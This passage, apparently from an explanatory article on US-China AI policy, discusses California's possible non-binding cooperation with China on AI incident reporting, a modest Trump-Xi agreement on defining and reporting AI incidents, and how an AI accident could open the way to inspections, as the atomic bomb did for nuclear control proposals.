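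The two powers might also begin with something smaller than a treaty. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might move slowly but California could try cooperation first. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, but California has signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese ministries. It could similarly compare rules for reporting AI incidents, although it could not promise China anything about chips or military systems.

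Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will also have trade to discuss, because their truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Both governments could accept a modest agreement that defines an AI incident and sets a deadline for reporting one, even without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Inspections would require a much larger change of mind in Washington, or a serious accident. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that governments seriously considered extreme proposals for controlling nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951, amid the shock of the atomic bomb. If an AI accident created a similar opening, governments that had already tried inspections on themselves could propose a tested system.
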